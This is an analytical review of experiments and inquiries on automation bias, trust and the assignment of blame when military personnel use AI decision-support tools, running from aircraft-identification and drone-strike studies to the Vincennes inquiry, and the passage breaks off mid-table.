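Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary explanations of an AI's advice with three designs that made people think harder by having them ask for the advice, wait for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. When the AI was wrong, these designs reduced overreliance significantly more than the explanations did. When it was right, people did about equally well with either approach. But participants liked and trusted the more demanding designs less, even though they performed better with them. An army that chooses software by user preference could easily pick the version that leads to more mistakes.

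Friction also takes time, which some military tasks don't allow. Staff who have studied a target for a week can easily wait another ten seconds, but a crew defending against an incoming missile can't.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two further kinds of friction. A reflection machine is a program that presents the user with questions about the advice instead of more advice. The questions for an analyst might include why the software labelled a warehouse an arms store, what else could explain the trucks, and what information is missing. A defeater is a built-in signal that the advice may be wrong. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the basis for the advice, such as a notice that the model has not been tested on snow. A rebutting defeater provides evidence for a different conclusion, such as a record of flour deliveries to the warehouse.

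Both tools are still proposals. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research suggesting that prompts to reflect can encourage critical thinking, but they give no error rates for either tool. They also acknowledge that reflection takes time, that users may come to answer the questions mechanically, and that too many defeaters could overload people or teach them to ignore the warnings. That last worry is serious because Skitka's "Verify" message failed, though a defeater would at least tell the user what to look at.

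They argue that reflection machines carry less risk of automation bias because they ask questions instead of stating facts. This is too optimistic, since questions can also steer people. "Have you considered that the trucks come only at night?" points towards an arms store, and an analyst who has answered five such questions may feel that she has checked when she has only looked where the program directed her. Rebutting defeaters seem more promising for targeting because they put contrary evidence on the screen, and Skitka's students stopped favouring the computer when they could see such evidence there. But the system must have that evidence. If nobody has entered the flour deliveries, no defeater will appear, and the analyst may be reassured by its absence.

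### From students to commanders

Skitka's students took part for course credit and faced no consequences for mistakes. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because real danger might make officers either more careful or more dependent on the machine. Skitka varied the distance to the nearest airport in her engine-fire scenario and found that it did not affect participants' choices, but they were not in real danger. Sato and colleagues (2020) found that participants in a high-risk simulation trusted an imperfect warning system more, especially when they were busy, regardless of its actual reliability. Automation bias is not confined to students, though, since professional pilots and doctors have shown it too.

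The students also had gauges that they knew were always right, which commanders usually lack. A commander's other sources may be old, incomplete or planted by the enemy, so it is sometimes a mistake to trust them over the software's advice. Experimenters can count errors because they introduced them. After a strike, it may take months to establish who was in the building, and the officers involved may never find out and so never get the feedback that teaches people when to check.

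Institutions create pressures that laboratory experiments leave out. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that software for predicting reoffending was reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced their professional risk. American doctors who depart from a prescription-monitoring system's recommendations may be flagged as overprescribers. An officer who wrongly overrules a targeting system may likewise have more to explain than one who followed it. If so, an officer could defer to the system without any automation bias, and training him to recognise that bias would not change his reasons for deferring.

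Finally, most of these experiments tested one person working alone at a screen. A commander usually receives a recommendation after several people have handled it, and she can ask them what they checked. Whether she does, and whether a junior analyst would admit to accepting a label without checking it, depends on rank, habit and the time available. Skitka's flight experiments were not designed to measure these factors.

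## Experiments with military tasks and military participants

Few of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review of automation bias dealt with national security. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a simple military task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They later helped repeat the experiment with future army officers, which allows a rough comparison between soldiers and civilians.

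### Identifying aircraft with advice

Participants compared a pictured aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned each time whether they were right. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder, with seven or ten seconds for each answer and some of the aircraft's features partly or completely hidden. After most answers, a "team member" made a recommendation, and participants could keep or change their answer.

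Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether this adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm. They also varied whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right. About half of the recommendations were wrong, and there were only two possible answers, so the advice was no more accurate than a coin toss, even when they described the adviser as extensively tested. Participants got feedback only in the practice rounds, so they had little chance of finding this out.

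Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a person's first answer about half the time, so participants probably switched in nearly half of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them.

The main finding is about people's background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn scored this background using people's familiarity with the subject, their experience using AI or programming, and their answers to two quiz questions. The table shows the estimated chance that people would change their answer after advice from an algorithm.

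| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On their interpretation, people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

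However, the table shows only how often people changed their answers, not whether they were right to. The 16% at the top could reflect good judgement or stubbornness. One result in the appendix suggests good judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, about 50% of the changes made by those with the least AI background were correct, rising to nearly 70% for those with more.

The top of the curve is also based on few people. On a scale from 0 to 1, three quarters of the participants had a combined score below about 0.31, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly. The curve compares different people at one point in time, so it doesn't show that a beginners' course in AI would make a soldier trust it too readily.

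More skilled participants were also less likely to change their answers after an algorithm's advice. Those who got every practice picture right did so 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Participants followed the well-tested human analyst most often, but they preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn defended recruiting participants from the general public by arguing that the personnel who identify aircraft are fairly junior, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. The next experiment gives a reason to doubt this argument.

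### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn and colleagues, reports results from 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point who took the same test in May 2025. The researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny amount of course credit for completing the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

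The main analysis covers only the algorithm's advice in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough for participants to work out the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to match wrong advice, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, estimated by regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The regression controls for practice accuracy, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Its 95% confidence intervals for the cadets (4.4% to 12.1%) and the public (15.0% to 21.3%) do not overlap. Kahn and colleagues had also expected cadets to show less aversion. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

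Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when Kahn and colleagues described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public (11.7% and 11.4%). The overall switching rates in the summary tables are about twice as high, but cadets switched less than the public in both sets of figures.

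Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. But the adviser labelled "extensively tested" was no more reliable than the other one, so the cadets were trusting a label. That is sensible when labels are accurate, but it might make cadets easier to mislead than the public if a supplier exaggerated how much testing it had done.

### What the percentages count

The regression estimates are about twice the raw figures, which is odd because the adjustment is supposed to make the two groups more comparable. The difference seems to arise because the two sets of figures include different trials.

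Kahn and colleagues calculate the raw figures from 516 trials by cadets and 1,592 by the public. Each person had five easier rounds, and an algorithm gave the advice in about four-ninths of them, so there should have been about 524 trials with algorithmic advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the public. The actual totals are so close to these numbers that they must include nearly all such trials, whether the advice was right or wrong. The regression, however, uses only trials with wrong advice.

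Cadets switched to a wrong answer 20 times and the public 143 times. If half of the advice was wrong, cadets switched in 20 of 258 trials with wrong advice (about 8%) and the public in 143 of 796 (about 18%). The regression gives nearly the same figures, so adjusting for people's backgrounds changed very little. These percentages are a better guide to how often people follow wrong advice than percentages of all trials, which include trials where the advice was right.

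Even the larger percentages probably understate the problem, because they include trials where the participant's first answer was wrong and the algorithm agreed with it, leaving no right answer to abandon. If first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in the practice rounds, where cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, cadets would have abandoned a right answer in about 10% of the trials where wrong advice contradicted it, and the public in about 35%. This estimate is rough because the test rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds did not, but it suggests that the true gap between cadets and the public could be wider than the published one.

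The aversion figures have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion among the cadets and 718 among the public. If half of the advice was correct, both groups rejected about 90% of the correct advice. But participants whose first answer was correct already agreed with that advice, so they had nothing to reject. Even if the cadets had guessed every first answer at random, correct advice would have contradicted them in only about 129 trials, far fewer than 229.

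The 229 cases therefore probably include many cadets who started with the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer. Judging by the totals, it also seems to mix aversion with agreement. So the experiment doesn't establish that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms, or that aversion is more common than automation bias in either group.

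### Whether training explains the gap

The difference in following wrong advice looks real, although it rests on only 20 errors by cadets. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and teaching about AI help explain it, but say they can't prove this.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, about what they would get by guessing, even with no time limit. Somebody who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, but a cadet who can read the picture has good reason to stick with her answer. Practice accuracy didn't predict errors in the regression, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so controlling for it wouldn't fully remove the effect of skill.

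The groups also took the test three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI changed little in that time, yet they also attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to the gap. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were also more likely to be men (72% against 43%) and to have a background in science or engineering (59% against 36%).

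Teaching about AI does not seem to explain the gap. The cadets had more AI background, with an average score of 0.41 against 0.25, but in the regression AI background did not predict errors, while being at West Point did. West Point may matter for some other reason, such as whom it admits, how it teaches people to make decisions, or how seriously cadets take a survey their course director sends them. This evidence is limited because the regression tested only for a straight-line relationship, and Horowitz and Kahn's theory predicts a curve.

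Researchers could isolate the effect of training by giving a random half of a class a lesson on automation bias and then testing everyone. In Skitka's similar experiment with students, such a lesson reduced errors of commission. West Point's training therefore plausibly helps, but this comparison can't show that it does.

### Simulated strikes on random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a task with seemingly higher stakes. Participants imagined that they were directing a drone, and the instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered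 again before choosing to fire a missile or withdraw.

The robot's opinion was random. The table shows what happened in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and an online version with 423.

| | Laboratory | Online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
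| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

When the robot agreed, nearly everyone kept their answer, and their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points, even though its agreement was random and gave them no reason to be more confident.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and participants did credit the robot with a skill it lacked. The online participants rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average, and their own at 2.9. But it isn't clear that they reasoned badly, since they were unsure of their own answers and never learned who had been right. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have become suspicious of a robot that disagreed with them half the time, but 12 rounds gave them little chance to notice this. A person who is right 70% of the time and a good robot that is right 80% of the time will disagree in 38% of rounds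 if their mistakes are unrelated. That is four or five rounds out of 12, compared with about six for the random robot.

The experiment is better evidence of how readily people assume that an unfamiliar machine is competent, since participants did so even after the robot had warned them that it could make mistakes. An army that gives analysts a new system without its test results should expect many of them to make the same assumption.

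The reported rate of deferring to the AI was far higher among Holbrook's participants than among the West Point cadets, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. The tasks also differed in what people could check. The easier aircraft pictures contained enough information to work out the answer, but in Holbrook's drone task the symbol had disappeared and people had to rely on memory. An analyst who can't reopen the footage is in much the same position.

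Making the robot less human-like had little effect on how often people followed it. In the laboratory, people were as likely to follow a robot on a screen as one standing in the room. Online, they changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with a human-like robot, 69% with a talking machine that didn't look human, and 65% with a machine that showed its opinion in a text box. So Erskine's advice to avoid human-like features would have prevented very little of this reliance, though it might still affect whom people blame.

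Holbrook and colleagues say they designed the task to make the stakes feel grave, not to model real military targeting. This seems to have worked to some extent, since participants who first answered "civilians" were less willing to change their minds than those who first answered "enemies". But the participants were students and members of the public, so the results can't show what a trained operator would do.

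### Sonar operators awake for 24 hours

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) measured how often serving personnel accept a machine's mistakes. They analysed the results of 36 people on active duty with formal training in finding threats on the sea floor, a task an operator might do before ships pass through hostile waters. Kahn and colleagues later described their West Point results as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population, which is too strong given this earlier study.

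The participants searched sonar images for three types of object, one of which was their main target. An automated aid drew a dashed circle around anything that looked like the main target, and the operator had to accept or reject each circle. The aid missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates similar to those of systems in service. Smith and colleagues kept these rates secret. Each person worked four sessions while staying awake for about 24 hours, and did one of the first two without the aid.

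| Sessions with the aid | Accepted false circles | Rejected correct circles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morning or evening of the first day | 27% | 22% |
| Just after midnight | 21% | 17% |
| Next morning | 23% | 19% |

Even rested and trained operators accepted about a quarter of the false circles. The aid did not increase the share of main targets they found, which was 79% with or without it. The percentages for correct circles are imprecise because each session contained only five main targets, so one wrong rejection could change a person's rate by 20 points or more.

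Fatigue had no clear effect on how often operators wrongly accepted or rejected the circles. But by the last session, their confidence was a slightly worse indicator of whether they were right, and they trusted the aid less. Naval staff use an operator's confidence rating to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object, so a tired operator might find as many mines as before but still lead staff to send divers to the wrong place.

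Smith and colleagues expected the aid to keep fatigue from hurting performance. Performance did hold up, but the experiment can't show that the aid was the reason, because no one worked without it while tired. The operators had also practiced more by the time they were tired, which may have hidden some of the harm from lack of sleep. Their average time with the aid fell from 103 minutes to 73, which could mean that they had become more skilled or that they were hurrying so they could sleep.

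### Moral advice from a familiar robot

The participants in these experiments had only just met their adviser, but the 62 US military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) first spent three months in command-and-control exercises with one that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

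The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. Their five options ranged from saving all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to saving all the soldiers, with about 4 million. After their first choice, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. In response, 49% of the cadets with the robot adviser and 48% of those with the human adviser changed their choice. The adviser then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice the first time, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original choice.

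This doesn't measure automation bias, because the dilemma has no agreed right answer. The experiment also had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their choice only because someone asked them again. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two advisers.

The second change of mind is the more useful result for designers of decision-support systems. If an adviser can change people's minds and then change them back, the order in which it presents considerations may decide the outcome. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values together. A targeting program that followed this advice would show the military gain and the expected civilian harm on the same screen, so that an officer saw both before deciding on a strike.

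### What the designs leave out

None of the experiments isolates errors of omission. At West Point, participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer, so Kahn and colleagues could study only the effect of wrong advice. The sonar aid missed some targets, but the overall detection rates combine those targets with the ones it circled. To test for omission, researchers could use an aid that normally flags enemy aircraft but fails to flag a few. The cadets might do much worse on such a test, since Skitka's training did not reduce errors of omission.

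Every participant also decided alone. Suppose two cadets check the same label and each accepts 8% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, about 0.6% of wrong labels will get past both, but if the second cadet accepts whatever the first has approved, 8% will. A real targeting staff could be closer to either case, depending on how much its members rely on one another's judgments, and an experiment on individuals can't measure that.

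Participants also did not have to contradict a superior. A lieutenant who doubts a label may keep quiet if a colonel has already endorsed the target. Kahn and colleagues call for tests with non-commissioned officers, other services and mid- and late-career personnel. They also point out that standing procedures might require more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants. An operator who followed such a procedure could make the same error as someone with automation bias, but the fault would lie mainly with the senior officers who had approved the procedure. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with whole teams to distinguish these cases.

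Of these experiments, only the sonar study varied fatigue, and its operators sat in a quiet booth. Combat adds fear and noise, and may last for weeks. The consequences of participants' decisions were also imaginary. Cadets received course credit for completing the survey, even if they had shot down a friendly aircraft in the scenario.

Finally, the West Point figures combine two kinds of mistake. Wrong advice could lead a cadet to identify a friendly aircraft as an enemy, which might kill its crew, or an enemy aircraft as friendly, which might let an attack through. People may well resist one kind of wrong advice more than the other, since Holbrook's participants were more reluctant to switch from "civilians" to "enemies" than the other way round. To know how often its officers would fire on their own side, an army needs a separate figure for that mistake.

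## Experiments and surveys on how people assign agency and blame

An analyst who accepts a wrong label may be relying on the software as she would on a thermometer. Or she may think that the software made the decision and should be held responsible for it, a mistake Erskine calls misplaced responsibility. Researchers can't distinguish these by counting how often people follow advice, because the analyst accepts the label in both cases.

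### What would show that people see a moral agent

Suppose a strike kills patients at a clinic because the software labelled it an arms store. An analyst who regards the software as an instrument will want someone to repair or withdraw it. She might still say it was "to blame", but mean only that it caused the deaths, as people blame a storm for a power cut. If she regards it as a moral agent, she will think it wronged the patients, and perhaps that its guilt reduces her own.

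Researchers therefore need to ask about cause and blame separately. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) do this for harmful events involving AI, and also ask what was foreseeable. Trust is similarly ambiguous. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) distinguish trust in a system's reliability, like the trust someone has in a watch to keep good time, from the kind people place in one another.

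We learn less than we might expect by asking people directly how much moral agency a machine has. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants judged an AI or a human driver who had to choose whom to sacrifice. On average, they gave the human a moral agency score of 3.52 and the AI 3.06. But the human scored 4.34 after a utilitarian decision, which aims at the least total harm, and only 2.68 after a decision that followed a moral rule. On Erskine's account, the human driver is a moral agent in both cases, so the scores probably reflect whether participants approved of the decision.

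A better test would give every participant the same story about an operator who has one minute to decide, with identical footage and software error rates. Half would read that the software applies a fixed rule, and half that it decides for itself. If the second half blamed the operator less, the most likely reason would be that they thought the software shared her guilt.

### How responsible cadets and officers feel

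Researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy have tested whether military personnel feel less responsible when a machine helps them. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), Salatino, Prével and colleagues had 31 cadets play drone operators watching a schematic radar screen. If an enemy appeared and a cadet held fire, five allies would die, but attacking might hit allies standing nearby.

Each cadet completed one block without help, one with information about the enemy and the risk to allies, and one with a recommendation. After each block, he rated how responsible he felt for his decisions, from -100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely).

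| Help from the system | Felt responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84 | 94.1% |
| Information | 72 | 92.6% |
| Recommendation | 59 | 95.8% |

Cadets felt significantly less responsible when the system gave them information or a recommendation than when they had no help, but the difference between the two kinds of help was not statistically significant. It is hard to attribute the drop with information alone to cadets seeing the system as a moral agent, because the system gave no advice and was little more than a gauge. They may have thought that they had done less of the work. Even with a recommendation, their average rating was well towards the "responsible" end of the scale.

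Salatino and colleagues also indirectly measured the cadets' sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing things through one's own actions. People tend to perceive the delay between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is, an illusion called intentional binding. The cadets therefore estimated the time between pressing a key and hearing a tone. Their estimates didn't change significantly with the system's help, so they may have felt just as much agency even though they reported less responsibility.

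The illusion was weaker in trials where an attack endangered allies, which would suggest that people feel less agency when a decision is morally difficult. This result is unreliable, though, because a programming flaw may have distributed the real delays unevenly between types of trial. The flaw doesn't undermine the comparison between levels of help, because every block contained the same mix of delays.

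The ratings were also a poor predictor of behavior. Cadets rated their responsibility 25 points lower when they received a recommendation than when they had no help, but the share of trials in which they attacked did not change significantly.

A second experiment found a much smaller drop in responsibility ratings with AI. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers on scenarios that could also involve civilians and infrastructure. Participants had 15 or 4 seconds to decide, and rated their responsibility after each decision on the same scale. The average rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. Time pressure lowered the average from 73.3 to 70.8.

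A six-point difference is only 3% of the scale. The loss may have been smaller because participants reviewed the scenario before they saw the AI's recommendation, and so could form their own view. They also saw the outcome before rating themselves, and the analysis doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones.

In both papers, Salatino and colleagues connect the lower ratings to people's tendency to blame machines. That is possible, but neither experiment measured how responsible participants thought the machine was. A person can feel less responsible without thinking that anyone or anything else is more responsible, as a driver might after skidding on ice.

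In a related preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, the AI sometimes gave cadets and officers obviously wrong advice. They were more likely to make the wrong choice when the AI recommended it, and time pressure didn't strengthen this effect. They again felt less responsible when working with the AI, but seemed to correct for this when its advice was wrong. If they had regarded it as a moral agent, its mistakes would have given them an excuse to feel less responsible.

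The presence of a partner might alone explain some of the loss. Past studies had found that people's sense of agency tends to weaken when others are present and able to act. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* reports that virtual partners affect it much as human ones do. A targeting program that could act if the analyst did not might therefore weaken the analyst's sense of agency, even if the analyst knows it is only software.

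### Commanders with human and robot subordinates

Commanders already rely on others to carry out their decisions, so their sense of responsibility may be weak before any machine is involved. Oimann and Salatino (2025) review the psychological evidence in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, published in *AI and Ethics*. Command responsibility is a legal doctrine that makes superiors liable for crimes by subordinates under their control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Oimann and Salatino examine whether the doctrine could also cover autonomous weapons.

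In a 2018 experiment by Caspar and colleagues, volunteers took turns as a commander, a subordinate who gave painful shocks, and the victim. Commanders had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered a shock than when they gave it themselves, and so did subordinates when they obeyed orders rather than choosing freely. So people can lose some of their sense of agency in a hierarchy made up entirely of humans.

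Caspar's group later compared human and robot subordinates, and commanders rated themselves as more responsible when they gave orders to the robot. This is evidence against the idea that people shift responsibility to a machine as readily as to a person. But the robot carried out orders, whereas decision-support software gives advice, and an officer may find it easier to blame software that advised him than a machine that did what he told it to.

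Oimann and Salatino rightly say that a commander who doesn't feel responsible may still be responsible. They cite Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general sentenced to death for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines. His case was controversial because people disputed whether he had known about the crimes or could have stopped them, and his feelings had no bearing on either question. The psychological findings matter more for prevention, because commanders who expect a machine to be blamed may use it more often or supervise it less.

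### How observers divide blame

Oimann and Salatino describe a study by Kneer and Christen in which participants in Japan, Germany and the United States judged Sparrow's hypothetical case of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible. Japanese participants still held its commander as responsible as one who had sent a human pilot, and the Germans and Americans held him more responsible.

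In all three countries, the commander who sent the machine still got less blame than a human pilot who committed the crime himself. Oimann and Salatino interpret the difference as responsibility that nobody has taken over from the machine. This assumes that a crime comes with a fixed amount of responsibility. Erskine denies that assumption, and Oimann and Salatino acknowledge that other philosophers dispute it. The participants may instead have thought that deliberately bombing soldiers who have surrendered is worse than sending a weapon that might do so.

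The story may also have encouraged participants to see the machine as an agent. Sparrow's machine acts for its own reasons, and Oimann and Salatino cite research in which people blamed robots more when the description called them autonomous. Someone who blames the machine in Sparrow's story has accepted that it acts for its own reasons, and may not blame a program that draws boxes on drone footage.

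In another experiment, Malle and colleagues had participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent. Each could launch a strike to prevent a terrorist attack, at the risk of killing a child, or cancel the strike to protect the child. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports that participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the machines about equally for either decision.

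Perhaps participants saw the pilot, but not the machines, as part of a chain of command that would have justified the strike. Whatever the reason, they seem to have treated the machines differently from both a pilot and a missile, which people wouldn't normally blame at all. The experiment compared machines with a human in the same role, so it doesn't show how people would divide blame between a program and the officer who accepted its advice.

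Findings from the wider research are mixed. Tossell and colleagues summarise experiments in which people blamed humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful inaction. This doesn't match the blame Malle's pilot received for cancelling. In one study of traffic accidents, people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver. In another, people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly and put more blame on the automation and its designers. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* concludes that research has not settled how people judge AI.

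For decision support, the most relevant question is how an AI's involvement changes the blame people place on the human. Oimann and Salatino cite findings that people blame humans who monitor an AI less than they blame members of all-human teams. If an inquiry shared this tendency, it might excuse an officer too easily. But people might also be right to assign less blame, if someone monitoring an AI has less control than someone working with colleagues he can question. To distinguish these explanations, the stories used in the experiments would have to give the human equal control in both cases.

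### Human-like design and language

Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, argues that words such as "ethical" and "responsible" encourage soldiers to believe that a machine can reason about morality. They may then treat it as a moral authority. He cites a similar warning from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that treating unmanned systems as capable of moral reasoning distracts from writing suitable rules of engagement.

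People become attached to machines. Oimann and Salatino describe American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who named their PackBot robots, gave them battlefield promotions, risked their lives for them and mourned them when they were destroyed. Such attachment could make an army slower to send a robot into danger but, like the colonel's pity for the mine-clearing robot, it isn't evidence of how people assign blame.

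Experiments on blame have produced mixed results. Tossell and colleagues report that the difference in how people blame humans and robots shrinks when the robot has human-like features. This suggests that such features make people judge a machine more as they would a person. But *Low-rank human-like agents* reports in its title that people trusted human-like agents of low rank more and blamed them less. If looking human simply made a machine seem more responsible, people should have blamed these agents more. They may instead have been forgiving, as they would be towards a junior colleague.

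That result is a warning for designers because an army that presented its targeting software as a helpful young lieutenant could make officers more tolerant of the software's mistakes without making it more accurate.

Johnson claims that people feel less responsible for a task when the interface is human-like and use the machine as a scapegoat, though he also thinks that human-like behaviour could increase the blame on designers and operators. His article reports no experiment. In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, human-like design made little difference to how often people followed the robot, but this result does not show how such design affects blame.

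### Using a machine to avoid a hard choice

Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) call machines that stand between people and those they affect "moral proxies." They note that people can use these machines to disguise or carry out questionable acts.

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided money with another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved the AI gave significantly less. Participants who generally care more about others were more likely to involve it, probably because they would have felt worse about openly keeping the money. Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it.

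This is some of the best evidence that perceived agency is related to conduct, but it is correlational. Some participants may have believed from the start that the AI would share responsibility, while others may have said so to justify what they had done.

Scientific American reports on research in which thousands of participants were more likely to cheat when they delegated a task to AI, especially when they could give instructions that did not explicitly ask for cheating. A vague instruction was enough to let them avoid saying what they wanted, whether or not they believed the machine was a moral agent. A headquarters could similarly tell its software to produce as many targets as possible without specifying how much harm to civilians is acceptable.

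The participants in these experiments gained from behaving badly, but an officer usually gains nothing by bombing a clinic. The comparison is closer when he does gain something, such as meeting a quota or avoiding an argument with his superior.

### Caution among military personnel

Some experiments found that military personnel did not defer to AI recommendations. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the findings of two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to reject its recommendations, especially when the collateral damage would be high. Explaining the recommendations reduced this tendency and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

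The researchers call this algorithm aversion, but an officer who rejects a strike because it would kill many civilians may be making the judgement the law requires. The pattern is also the opposite of what we would expect if personnel thought the software would take the blame, because they would then have most reason to follow it when many civilians might die.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee watched 12 filmed scenes and decided in each one whether to shoot a person who might be a threat. Some scenes had correct AI-style labels, some had incorrect ones and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants chose correctly.

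The trainees knew that the labels could be wrong and could usually see whether the person held a rifle or a camera, so they had little need of the labels. The estimates were also imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Its results are more relevant to a soldier looking at a clear picture than to an analyst who depends on software to combine phone records.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, showing the officers imaginary systems that differed in several features at once to estimate how much each feature affected their trust. Their trust seemed to depend on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

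In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Lushenko also treats trust as a belief about performance. An officer can hold that belief about a missile without regarding it as a moral agent. Trust may still affect how well the system works, since Lushenko warns that distrust can slow the approval of targets.

An officer's trust in a system doesn't reliably predict whether he will approve it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve systems they don't trust. An officer who does this hasn't overestimated the software or mistaken it for a colleague, but the analyst who receives the system may take his approval as a sign that it works.

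## Official inquiries into air-defence failures

An official inquiry starts from a real disaster, unlike an experiment on automated advice, in which researchers plant the errors and nobody dies. Investigators can compare what a machine recorded with what a frightened crew reported, and ask who trained the crew and chose its equipment. But they can't rerun the event with one thing changed, and armed forces rarely publish an inquiry into a decision that went well.

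### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the Aegis data tapes.

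The crew of the Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and sharp turns were throwing books and equipment around the control room. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport where the airliner took off 27 minutes late. In the previous month, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio; 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. The flight lasted about seven minutes, and Captain Will Rogers heard of a possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire.

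| | On the Aegis tapes | In the crew's reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transponder code | Mode III only | Mode II, linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude at missile launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |

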